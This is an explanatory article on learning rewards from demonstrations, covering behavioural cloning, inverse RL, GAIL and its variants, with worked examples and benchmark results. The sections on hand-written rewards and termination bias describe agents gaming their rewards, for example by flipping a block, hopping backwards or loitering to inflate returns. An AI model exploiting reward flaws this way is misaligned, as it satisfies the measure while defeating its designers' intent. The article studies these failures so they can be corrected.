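# Learning rewards from demonstrations and unlabelled experience

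## What is learned, and from which data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a board game, the rules can supply the reward, with one for a win and zero for a loss. No such rule exists for folding a shirt, and hand-written rewards go wrong often enough that researchers have looked for another source. Reward learning infers the reward from data, mainly recordings of experts doing the task and large collections of behaviour that nobody has graded. The methods come from robotics and simulated control, and since 2024 researchers have also used them to train language models.

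### A robot arm and a block

Suppose a robot arm bolted to a table must lift a block in front of it. The *state* is the situation at one instant, here the angle and speed of every joint and the position of the block. Often the arm has only a camera image, which shows part of the state, and most methods use the image in place of the state. An *action* is the command sent to the motors, usually a list of real numbers, one torque or velocity per joint. The *policy* is the rule, nearly always a neural network, that picks the action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An *episode* is one run from the starting position to the end. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains this vocabulary at textbook length for robots and virtual characters.

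Now let the arm earn a reward of 1 at every step at which the block is off the table, and 0 at every other step. Training does not aim at the reward of the moment. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, holding the block up for ever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the arm must first spend twenty steps reaching and gripping, the return is about 1.2. This is small, but it allows the arm to learn to reach, because reaching earns no reward itself but leads to states with a higher return. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so reaching would have no value.

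### Why hand-written rewards fail

A robot arm rewarded only for lifting a block struggles to learn, because it starts by moving at random and scores zero in every episode until it happens to lift the block. An engineer can speed up learning by adding a small reward for moving the gripper towards the block and a slightly larger one for touching it, but the arm may then learn to touch the block without lifting it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, places these two failures at opposite ends of a scale, which runs from rewards that are easy to optimise but stray from the designer's intent to rewards that match the intent but arrive too rarely to learn from. Even expert designers find a workable point between them only by trial and error.

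In a well-known case similar to the lifting task, an agent had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face (DeepMind, 2020). The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the post, *Specification gaming*, describes the rule more exactly, as a fixed bonus for grasping the block when its bottom face was above 3 centimetres. Under either rule, the agent could earn reward by flipping the block, and a lifting reward that measured the height of one face would have the same flaw.

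*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces odd solutions to flaws in the rewards rather than in the learning process. A simulated humanoid scripted, without any training, to hop while facing backwards or to rock in place collected about as much of the standard walking and crawling rewards as the high-scoring learned policies did. Language models can now write and revise reward code automatically, which saves labour, but the same study found that policies trained on such code can also score highly through unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

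### Copying the expert, and drifting

For many tasks, a demonstration is much easier to produce than a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where showing the movement is simple but designing a reward that elicits it can be hard. A person can steer a robot arm by remote control a hundred times and record every state and command. The most direct way to use those recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. Training raises the probability that a network gives to the expert's action in each demonstrated state. This requires no reward, and the arm does not have to move during training.

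The weakness appears when the arm moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The gripper comes down a centimetre to the left of the block. The expert never did that, so no demonstration covers this state, and the network's next command is a guess that takes the gripper even further from the demonstrated states. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

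*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε rather than the hoped-for Tε, because a mistake can happen at any step and can cause mistakes at every later step. For an episode of 400 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.04 and T²ε is 16.

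Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recordings. If training uses the logarithmic loss, the network can represent the expert, and the total reward stays within a fixed range, then the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such guarantees depend on matching the expert's choices exactly, which is feasible for words or chess moves but not for real-valued torques. For continuous actions, they construct worst-case problems in which any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps disturbances on its own. Executing several predicted actions in a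 row helps, as does using policies that draw their actions from a richer distribution. Cloning is also safe if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the states.

Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound applies beyond cloning to every method that learns from expert data alone, including methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations and never interact with the environment again. The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how the world responds to actions the expert did not take. The missing information can come from the expert or from the arm's own experience. Ross and colleagues use the expert. They let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and retrain on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this procedure, DAgger, as a standard remedy, but it requires an expert to be available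 for many rounds. Using the arm's own experience takes less of the expert's time, but the learner can't improve from that experience until it has a way to tell which parts were good.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* turns the usual problem round: given the expert's behaviour, find a reward under which that behaviour is the best possible. Write π_E for the expert's policy and E for an average over episodes. The reward r must then satisfy

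$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Training a policy on a suitable learned reward gives it an incentive to correct its course when it drifts, which behavioural cloning does not. For example, if the gripper is a centimetre to the left of the block, the policy learns to move back over the block because the return is higher there.

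Many different rewards make the expert's policy at least as good as every other policy. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, since all policies then tie. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this degeneracy the central issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and proposed choosing a reward that separates the expert from other policies as widely as possible. A reward that explains the demonstrations may therefore differ from the one the expert had in mind.

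A second idea makes the problem more tractable. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Cloning fits only the π(a|s) factor of the occupancy measure, and only in the states the expert visited. The other factor is a sum that measures how often the policy visits each state. If a robot arm drifts off course, this sum shows many visits to positions beside the block. Multiplying each visit count by its reward and adding the results gives the expected return, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under any reward function.

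*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that learning a reward and matching the expert's visits can lead to the same result. If the reward is unrestricted, inferring it from the expert and then training a policy on it yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. (The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) With a finite set of recordings, an exact match is undesirable because almost every state has a count of zero, and the arm would have to avoid good positions just because no demonstration included them. Practical methods therefore match the expert only approximately.

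### The data a team may hold

Which method is open to a team depends on its recordings. They come in five kinds.

- Demonstrations with actions: the log of a remote-controlled session, with the camera images and the motor commands side by side. Cloning requires these.
- Demonstrations with states only, as in a video of the block going up. Cloning has no commands to copy, but a reward that depends on the state alone can still use them. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, work with states alone by choice, partly because earlier work had found that this makes adversarial imitation more robust.
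- Examples of success: pictures of the block in the air, with no record of how it got there.
- Stored unlabelled experience. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, have in mind the logs that gather around any working robot, from human operators, scripted routines and other agents. The quality is mixed and unknown. Some episodes may belong to a different task, and some may be successes.
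- Fresh agent experience, which the arm produces while it trains. It covers exactly the states that the current policy reaches, and so exposes that policy's mistakes, but every episode takes robot time.

Stored logs and fresh attempts share one gap. Nobody has marked which episodes succeeded.

### How to count the agent's own attempts

Demonstrations show what to do, but to learn a reward from them, a method also needs something to compare them with. The only data available in quantity for this is behaviour from the agent itself or from similar agents. Researchers have found three ways to treat this behaviour.

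One approach is to treat the agent's unlabelled experience as negative examples. In GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon, a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to give high scores to expert data and low scores to agent data, and the agent's reward rises with its score. The negative label is nearly always correct while the agent is still failing at the task. Xu and Denil argue that this changes as the policy improves, because some of the agent's attempts now succeed and the discriminator must still separate them from the expert's successes, using any difference it can find.

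*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) drops the classifier and gives a fixed reward of 1 for each demonstrated step and 0 for each of the agent's own steps. A step with zero reward can still be worth taking, because the return carries value back from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them. But the agent's good and bad steps both receive 0, and as its expert-like steps accumulate, the effective reward for such behaviour decays. Żołna and colleagues point out that a classifier that perfectly separates demonstrations from everything else assigns these same rewards.

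The remaining option is to leave the attempts unlabelled, as a mixture of successes and failures. Xu and Denil's method, PURL, does this and trains the discriminator to distinguish success from failure instead of expert from agent. It treats the demonstrations as known successes and assumes a share of successes among the attempts, the *class prior* η, so that training can discount them. The method relies on the demonstrations being good throughout, but Santana notes that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot.

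Suppose a team has 100 demonstrations of lifting a block, all ending with the block in the air. It trains a discriminator to distinguish their final states from those of a robot arm's latest 100 attempts, using a discriminator whose only input is whether the block is raised. At first no attempt succeeds, so a raised block always comes from a demonstration and scores 1. A week later, 80 attempts succeed. Of the 180 raised blocks, 100 are now labelled positive and 80 negative, so the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a raised block came from a demonstration is 100/180, or about 0.56. The score for a successful lift has therefore dropped by almost half, even though lifting the block is what the team wanted the arm to do.

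That drop does little harm by itself, since a failed attempt still scores 0 and lifting remains the better choice. It becomes harmful when the discriminator sees the whole camera image. If the team recorded the demonstrations in daylight and the attempts under lamps, the lighting alone perfectly separates expert from agent. A discriminator that relies on the lighting makes fewer errors than one that relies on the block, and it scores even the arm's successful lifts close to 0.

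Fixed rewards are diluted in the same proportion. If training draws equally on the demonstrations and the attempts, 100 cases of a raised block earn a reward of 1 and 80 earn 0, so the average is again 0.56. Equal sampling keeps this average from falling below one half.

If the attempts are instead left unlabelled, with η set to 0.8, the discriminator that sees only the block gives a raised block a score of 1, whoever raised it. This is because the correction cancels the 80 successes out of the negative side, leaving only the 20 failures as negative examples. But 0.8 is right only for that week. The share of successes was zero on the first morning, and the team can track it exactly only by checking which attempts succeeded, which is the labelling it hoped to avoid.

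## Training a discriminator on expert and agent behaviour

In the block-lifting example, the score for a raised block fell from 1 to 0.56 as the arm's own attempts began to succeed. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) aims to continue this fall until the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Ho and Ermon train the discriminator and policy in alternation, a scheme they took from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. GAIL replaces the image generator with a policy and the images with pairs of state and action.

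### One round of training

Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the agent, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.) Training repeats four steps.

1. Collect rollouts. The arm runs its current policy for some episodes and records each state and action.
2. Fit the discriminator. It receives expert pairs labelled 1 and fresh agent pairs labelled 0, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss

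$$L(D) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

3. Score the rollouts. Each recorded step earns a reward that rises with D. GAIL's own choice is −log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy. A reinforcement learning step makes actions with a high return more likely.

The loss in step 2 is largest for confident mistakes. Scoring an expert pair at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and scoring it at 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Ho and Ermon take a single gradient step on the discriminator in each round instead of fitting it to completion. For step 4 they use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update.

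### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose that data are unlimited and that D can take any value at each pair independently. Let p_E and p_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the agent, rescaled so that each sums to 1. Minimising the loss then means maximising, at each pair separately,

$$p_E \log D + p_\pi \log(1-D).$$

The derivative with respect to D is zero where p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), which gives

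$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Rearranging gives D\*/(1 − D\*) = p_E/p_π. A well-fitted discriminator therefore estimates how many times more often the expert visits a pair than the agent does, without estimating either frequency directly.

Putting D\* back into the loss shows what the policy is working against:

$$L(D^*) = 2\log 2 - D_{JS}(p_\pi,p_E), \qquad D_{JS} = \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac{1}{2}(p_\pi+p_E).$$

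KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs, and it is zero only when p and q agree. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, defined here as twice the value in many textbooks. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 log 2, about 1.39, for behaviours that share no pairs. The policy update makes the agent's data harder to classify, which raises the discriminator's lowest achievable loss and so lowers D_JS. Ho and Ermon contrast this with older methods that matched the expert only on a fixed list of features and could miss any other differences. They also allow a bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by λ.

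### An example with three states

This example has three states, A, B and C, and ignores actions. The expert spends 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its time in them, and an untrained agent spends 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The best discriminator outputs 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 at A, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.50 at B and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 at C. The agent therefore gets the most reward in the state it visits too rarely and the least in the one it visits too often. The table tracks the agent as it shifts time from C to A.

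| Agent's time in A, B, C | D at A | D at B | D at C | D_JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.250 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.072 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.022 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gap between the best and worst states shrinks from 0.58 to 0.35, then 0.21, and finally zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the same end point, where the discriminator is forced to output 0.5 everywhere. Such a discriminator ranks no behaviour above any other, so it cannot be used to train a second policy from scratch.

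Alternating between discriminator and policy updates matters as much as the formula. Suppose the team froze the first discriminator, with its scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.17, and trained the policy on it to completion. The best policy would then spend all its time in A, if the task allowed it. That policy would be further from the expert than the untrained agent was, with a D_JS of 0.33 against 0.25. Refitting the discriminator would correct the error at once, because A would now score 0.375 and the two states the agent no longer visits would score 1. But a policy that swings from one extreme to the other may never settle, so GAIL needs small policy steps and frequent refitting.

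### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained each expert by reinforcement learning on the task's true reward, then gave the imitation methods between 1 and 25 recorded trajectories, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid, each of about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two of the older feature-matching methods, using policies of the same size for all of them. The table gives the mean return on six of the tasks with the smallest dataset.

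| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

With about 200 recorded pairs, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where cloning failed. More data helped cloning on most of these tasks, but on the humanoid it reached only 59% of the expert's return even with 240 trajectories. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm touches a target. It came close to the expert with few demonstrations, while GAIL with four trajectories did worse on average than random actions, which score −43. A small randomness bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. With 18 trajectories and a larger bonus, GAIL reached −5.0, still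 slightly behind cloning at −4.8.

GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed by having the agent gather a lot of its own experience. Each of the four non-humanoid running tasks in the table took 25 million steps (500 rounds of 50,000). A real robot arm that receives 20 commands a second would have to run continuously for about two weeks to take that many steps. Ho and Ermon say GAIL needed about as much interaction as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

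### Half a million trained agents

Later researchers usually changed several things at once, such as the loss, the reward formula and the learning algorithm, so it was hard to know which change had helped. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) put more than 50 such choices into one configurable program and trained over 500,000 agents. They used five running tasks and three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand: turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. Every learner received 11 demonstrations, thinned to one step in twenty. The team drew settings at random and judged each option by the 95th percentile of the runs that used it, roughly what an engineer could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours methods that learn fast.

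Some of the largest effects came from details that papers often leave out. Rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often mattered far more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. The discount factor was also among the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked everywhere. A plain network with a single hidden layer was the best discriminator.

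Orsini and colleagues found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy brought very small gains on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon, who introduced GAIL, had believed it would make the method much faster. The cloned policy performs well at first, but the discriminator and the critic (the network that estimates returns) start with random weights, and their first updates quickly make the policy worse.

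### Fresh rollouts or stored ones

TRPO is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns only from rollouts of the current policy and then discards them. An *off-policy* algorithm keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from each step many times. The current discriminator can score old steps as easily as new ones, so the stored data never have outdated rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues introduced an off-policy version of GAIL, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, in 2018. In the tests by Orsini and colleagues, three off-policy algorithms performed about equally well, and all needed far fewer steps than PPO, a widely used and nearly on-policy successor to TRPO.

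The discriminator can draw its negative examples from the same buffer, but then the derivation above no longer holds exactly, because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past behaviour. If the buffer in the three-state example holds equal shares of the four stages in the table, its average is 0.425, 0.3 and 0.275, and the discriminator gives 0.59, 0.50 and 0.27. The reward still pushes the current agent from C towards A, even though the agent already matches the expert exactly. The push weakens as matching behaviour fills the buffer.

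In practice this bias seems to do little harm. Orsini and colleagues got their best results when the discriminator's negatives came from the largest buffer available, probably because a large and varied set of negatives is harder for a small network to memorise.

The policy's training batches can also include expert steps, which the discriminator scores as it does agent steps. This brought only minor gains. On the humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 agent steps clearly hurt performance, perhaps because the discriminator had overfitted to the demonstrations and rewarded those steps too highly.

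### States, actions or transitions

The discriminator doesn't need actions as input. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes a variant by Torabi and colleagues that follows GAIL's scheme but compares only state transitions. A transition is a state together with the next one, so it shows movement that a single state cannot. For example, when a gripper is one centimetre above the block, the next state shows whether it is moving down or up.

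Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators performed almost as well on states alone as on states with actions. On the door task with human demonstrations, they performed better without the actions.

### Holding the discriminator back

GAIL's derivation assumes unlimited data, but a real discriminator sees a few thousand expert pairs, and in a continuous space no agent pair ever coincides with one of them exactly. A large enough network can separate the two sets perfectly. A gripper five centimetres from the expert's path and a gripper one centimetre from it then both score close to 0, so the policy gets no hint that the second is better. To prevent this, a *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

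$$\lambda\,\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\rVert - k\big)^2.$$

Here x̂ is a random point on the line between an expert pair and an agent pair, λ (not the λ in the randomness bonus) sets the strength of the penalty, and k, usually 0 or 1, is the desired steepness of the score. The penalty makes the score change gradually between agent-like and expert-like behaviour, so the policy can be rewarded for partial improvement. *Spectral normalisation* also does this, by rescaling the network's weights so that the output can't change faster than the input.

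Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis concluded in 2020 that off-policy GAIL needs a gradient penalty to work well. Orsini and colleagues disagree. They got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on the four easier running tasks, which included all but one of the tasks in the earlier study. Regularisation did help on the humanoid and hand tasks, and spectral normalisation was the best overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did as well as the gradient penalty. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's method, which fixed all other settings at a single configuration.

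Training the discriminator slowly is an alternative to regularising it. Without a regulariser inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, about 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The number of updates mattered less than the learning rate. Most runs trained the discriminator and the policy on equal numbers of batches, and doubling the discriminator's batches slightly improved performance on the hand tasks.

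All this tuning takes resources, and not everyone thinks it is worthwhile. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one common set-up. They found GAIL hard to apply in practice, partly because adversarial training is unstable, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods. This is compatible with the results of Orsini and colleagues, who compared versions of the adversarial method with one another and found their best settings through a search that few teams have the resources to run.

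### Human demonstrations differ

Robotics teams usually have human demonstrations, but nearly all the results so far come from experts that were themselves trained policies. Orsini and colleagues compared human demonstrations with those from trained policies on the door and hammer tasks, and several conclusions depended on which were used. Human data required stronger regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's habits than to a trained policy's. The best regulariser on both tasks was Xu and Denil's loss, which treats the agent's data as a mixture of successes and failures.

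The best reward formula also depended on whether the demonstrations were synthetic or human. The log-odds of D, used by a variant called AIRL, worked best with synthetic demonstrations, while GAIL's −log(1 − D) did better with human ones. Orsini and colleagues attribute this to the divergence that each formula reduces. Under a perfect discriminator, the log-odds reward corresponds to KL(p_π‖p_E), which is infinite if the agent ever enters a state that the expert never does. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D_JS, which stays finite. If the agent spends a tenth of its time in such a state, that state adds only 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to D_JS.

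A bounded penalty is useful when the agent cannot match the demonstrations exactly, as was the case here. The human operators decided when the task was done, and some took more than 200 steps, while every agent episode lasted exactly 200, so the agent had to make the same movement at a different speed. People also pause to think, so in the states where they pause, the most frequent recorded action is to do nothing and the useful action is rare.

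The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two tasks. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low returns and had probably failed. The door task's true reward is highest when the door is fully open, whereas a human might stop slightly short. The results suggest that a ranking of methods on synthetic demonstrations may not hold for human ones, and they support this warning more strongly than they support any single setting.

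### Diffusion and flow-matching discriminators

GAIL is still in use. Santana's 2025 textbook teaches it as one of three foundational methods of deep imitation learning, alongside behavioural cloning and DAgger, and researchers still compare new methods against it. Much of the recent work replaces the discriminator's plain network with a generative model, the kind used to produce images. DiffAIL and DRAIL, both from 2024, use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data.

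Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, use *flow matching* instead. A flow-matching model learns the velocities that carry random noise to realistic data. To train it, one takes a data point x₁ and a noise point x₀, picks a place between them, and asks the network for the direction x₁ − x₀. On inputs that resemble the training data the error is small, so the error can serve as a measure of distance from the data. FM-IRL trains one such network with a switch for "expert" or "agent" and computes the error of each state-action pair under both settings. If d_E and d_A are the two errors,

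$$D = \frac{e^{-d_E}}{e^{-d_E}+e^{-d_A}}.$$

Errors of 0.2 under "expert" and 0.4 under "agent" give D = 0.55. In a later version, the group first divides both errors by a temperature of 0.1, which raises D to 0.88.

The rest of the loop is the usual one, except that the policy also receives a penalty for straying from expert-like actions generated by the flow-matching model. The policy that acts is a small, fast network. The table gives average results on six simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. The first four rows are success rates and the last two are returns.

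| Task | Best cloned policy | GAIL | DRAIL | FM-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-goal | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Maze2d | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Hand-rotate | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fetch-pick | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 1,950 | 2,922 | 3,183 | 3,359 |
| Walker2d | 2,385 | 1,698 | 3,123 | 4,164 |

The diffusion discriminator beat GAIL's on five of six tasks, and FM-IRL beat both on all six. It is less clear how much of FM-IRL's lead comes from its discriminator. Performance fell when Wan and colleagues removed the action penalty on Fetch-pick, where a robot arm picks up a block and carries it to a goal, so part of the gain comes from something close to behavioural cloning.

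The baseline results also call for caution. AIRL scored about 8 on Hopper and −5 on Walker2d, although it uses the same log-odds reward as FM-IRL. Orsini and colleagues had found that reward the best for synthetic demonstrations, and the demonstrations here also came from trained policies. The low scores therefore suggest that the baseline's settings were poorly suited to the tasks.

A better discriminator cannot make up for bad demonstrations. On Walker2d, when the expert scored only 265, FM-IRL scored 99 and a diffusion policy trained by behaviour cloning scored 247. When the expert scored 5,357, FM-IRL scored 4,287 and the cloned policy scored 2,091.

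In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworked their method so that the flow-matching model proposes an action in each state the policy visits, much as a human expert does in DAgger. Balancing the reward with the proposed actions worked better than using the reward alone or letting the proposed actions dominate the training signal. The paper's results for weak and strong experts on Walker2d are identical to those in *FM-IRL* to two decimal places, so they do not count as a replication.

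### Motion priors for legged robots

For four-legged robots and animated characters, researchers often use a discriminator for style and an ordinary reward for the task. In *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), the discriminator compares the robot's state transitions with recorded animal or human movement, and a hand-written reward is used to specify where to go and how fast. The discriminator has to work from states alone because the recordings don't include motor commands.

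Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, show that 1.95 seconds of motion capture can be enough reference data. The recording covers one cycle of walking and one of trotting by a German Shepherd. They converted the dog's joint positions to the proportions of a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The discriminator is trained with a gradient penalty to output 1 for the dog's motion and −1 for the robot's. The style reward has a weight of 0.6 and the task reward 0.4. Training ran in simulation, with 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel.

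Most work of this kind uses PPO. Lessa and colleagues instead used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, with a buffer of a million steps. They made eight passes of policy training for each pass of discriminator training. On wavy ground, they raised the number of discriminator passes from one to four to keep training stable. The resulting gaits followed the dog's joint movements closely, and the final style reward was higher than with PPO.

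The joint movements are better evidence of a dog-like gait than the style reward is. Each run trains its own discriminator, so a higher style reward can mean that the gait is more dog-like or only that the discriminator has not adapted to the agent's current behaviour. If we ignore the gradient penalty, a perfect imitator facing the best possible discriminator would receive 0.75 of the maximum style reward, and a higher average would show that the discriminator had not fully adapted.

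## Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

The discriminator gives each step a probability D, which a formula must convert into a reward for training the policy. The common formulas all increase with D, so they rank single steps in the same order. But they differ in sign, and because a return adds up the rewards of many steps, the sign affects whether longer or shorter episodes have higher returns.

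### Three common formulas

The table applies the formulas to the first discriminator's scores for states A, B and C in the three-state example. All logarithms are natural.

| Reward | D = 0.75 | D = 0.50 | D = 0.17 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), from GAIL | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.19 | always positive |
| log D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.77 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D), from AIRL | 1.10 | 0 | −1.59 | either |

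The third formula, the log-odds of D, is the sum of the other two. With a well-fitted discriminator it equals log(p_E/p_π), so it is positive where the expert spends more time than the agent and negative where the expert spends less. GAIL's formula hardly separates low scores. It falls by only 0.18 as D drops from 0.17 to 0.01, while log D falls by 2.8.

A fourth proposal, FAIRL, uses the reward −xeˣ, where x is the log-odds. This reward peaks at a D of about 0.27, then falls, and is negative for every step that is more typical of the expert than of the agent. It is meant to make the policy spread out until it covers everything the expert does. In tests by Orsini and colleagues, FAIRL performed much worse than the other three, probably because the exponential can produce enormous values.

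### Why the sign changes what the policy learns

Each formula corresponds to a divergence between agent and expert only if all episodes have the same length, and in many tasks they don't. A simulator stops when a humanoid falls over, and a robot arm's episode may stop as soon as the block is in place. Ending an episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward from then on. An agent that would otherwise collect positive rewards therefore prefers to prolong the episode, while one that faces only negative rewards prefers to end it. This preference is *termination bias*, and it comes from the sign of the reward rather than from the task. Researchers often call the preference for prolonging episodes *survival bias*.

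Suppose the arm can finish its task in five steps that the discriminator scores at 0.5, or loiter for ever in a way that it scores at 0.1. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a discount of 0.99, the returns are

$$\text{finish: } 0.693\,(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^4) \approx 3.4, \qquad \text{loiter: } \frac{0.105}{1-0.99} \approx 10.5.$$

The discriminator correctly marks loitering as unlike the expert, but after 39 steps the many small rewards for loitering add up to more than the few large rewards for finishing.

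With log D, the problem reverses. Take a walking robot that could stay on its feet for ever at D = 0.5, or throw itself to the ground at once in a step that scores 0.1:

$$\text{survive: } \frac{-0.693}{1-0.99} \approx -69, \qquad \text{fall: } \log 0.1 \approx -2.3.$$

Falling is by far the cheaper option, even though the robot would have walked as well as the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which even a fully trained discriminator produces a higher return for a detour than for the expert's route. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step a reward near zero, because the expert never takes it. The step from 1 to 2 gets D = 1/2 and the step to the goal gets D = 2/3, so GAIL's formula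 gives rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. (The paper prints these as base-10 logarithms, 0.30 and 0.48.) With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last step, but here it is 63%.

### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the zero that follows the end of an episode, and their repair is to replace it with a learned value. When an episode reaches a terminal state, they add an *absorbing state* to the recording, which the agent enters next and never leaves. Every observation gains one extra number, which is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. They treat the demonstrations in the same way. The discriminator can then score the absorbing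 state like any other, and the return from the last real step T becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}.$$

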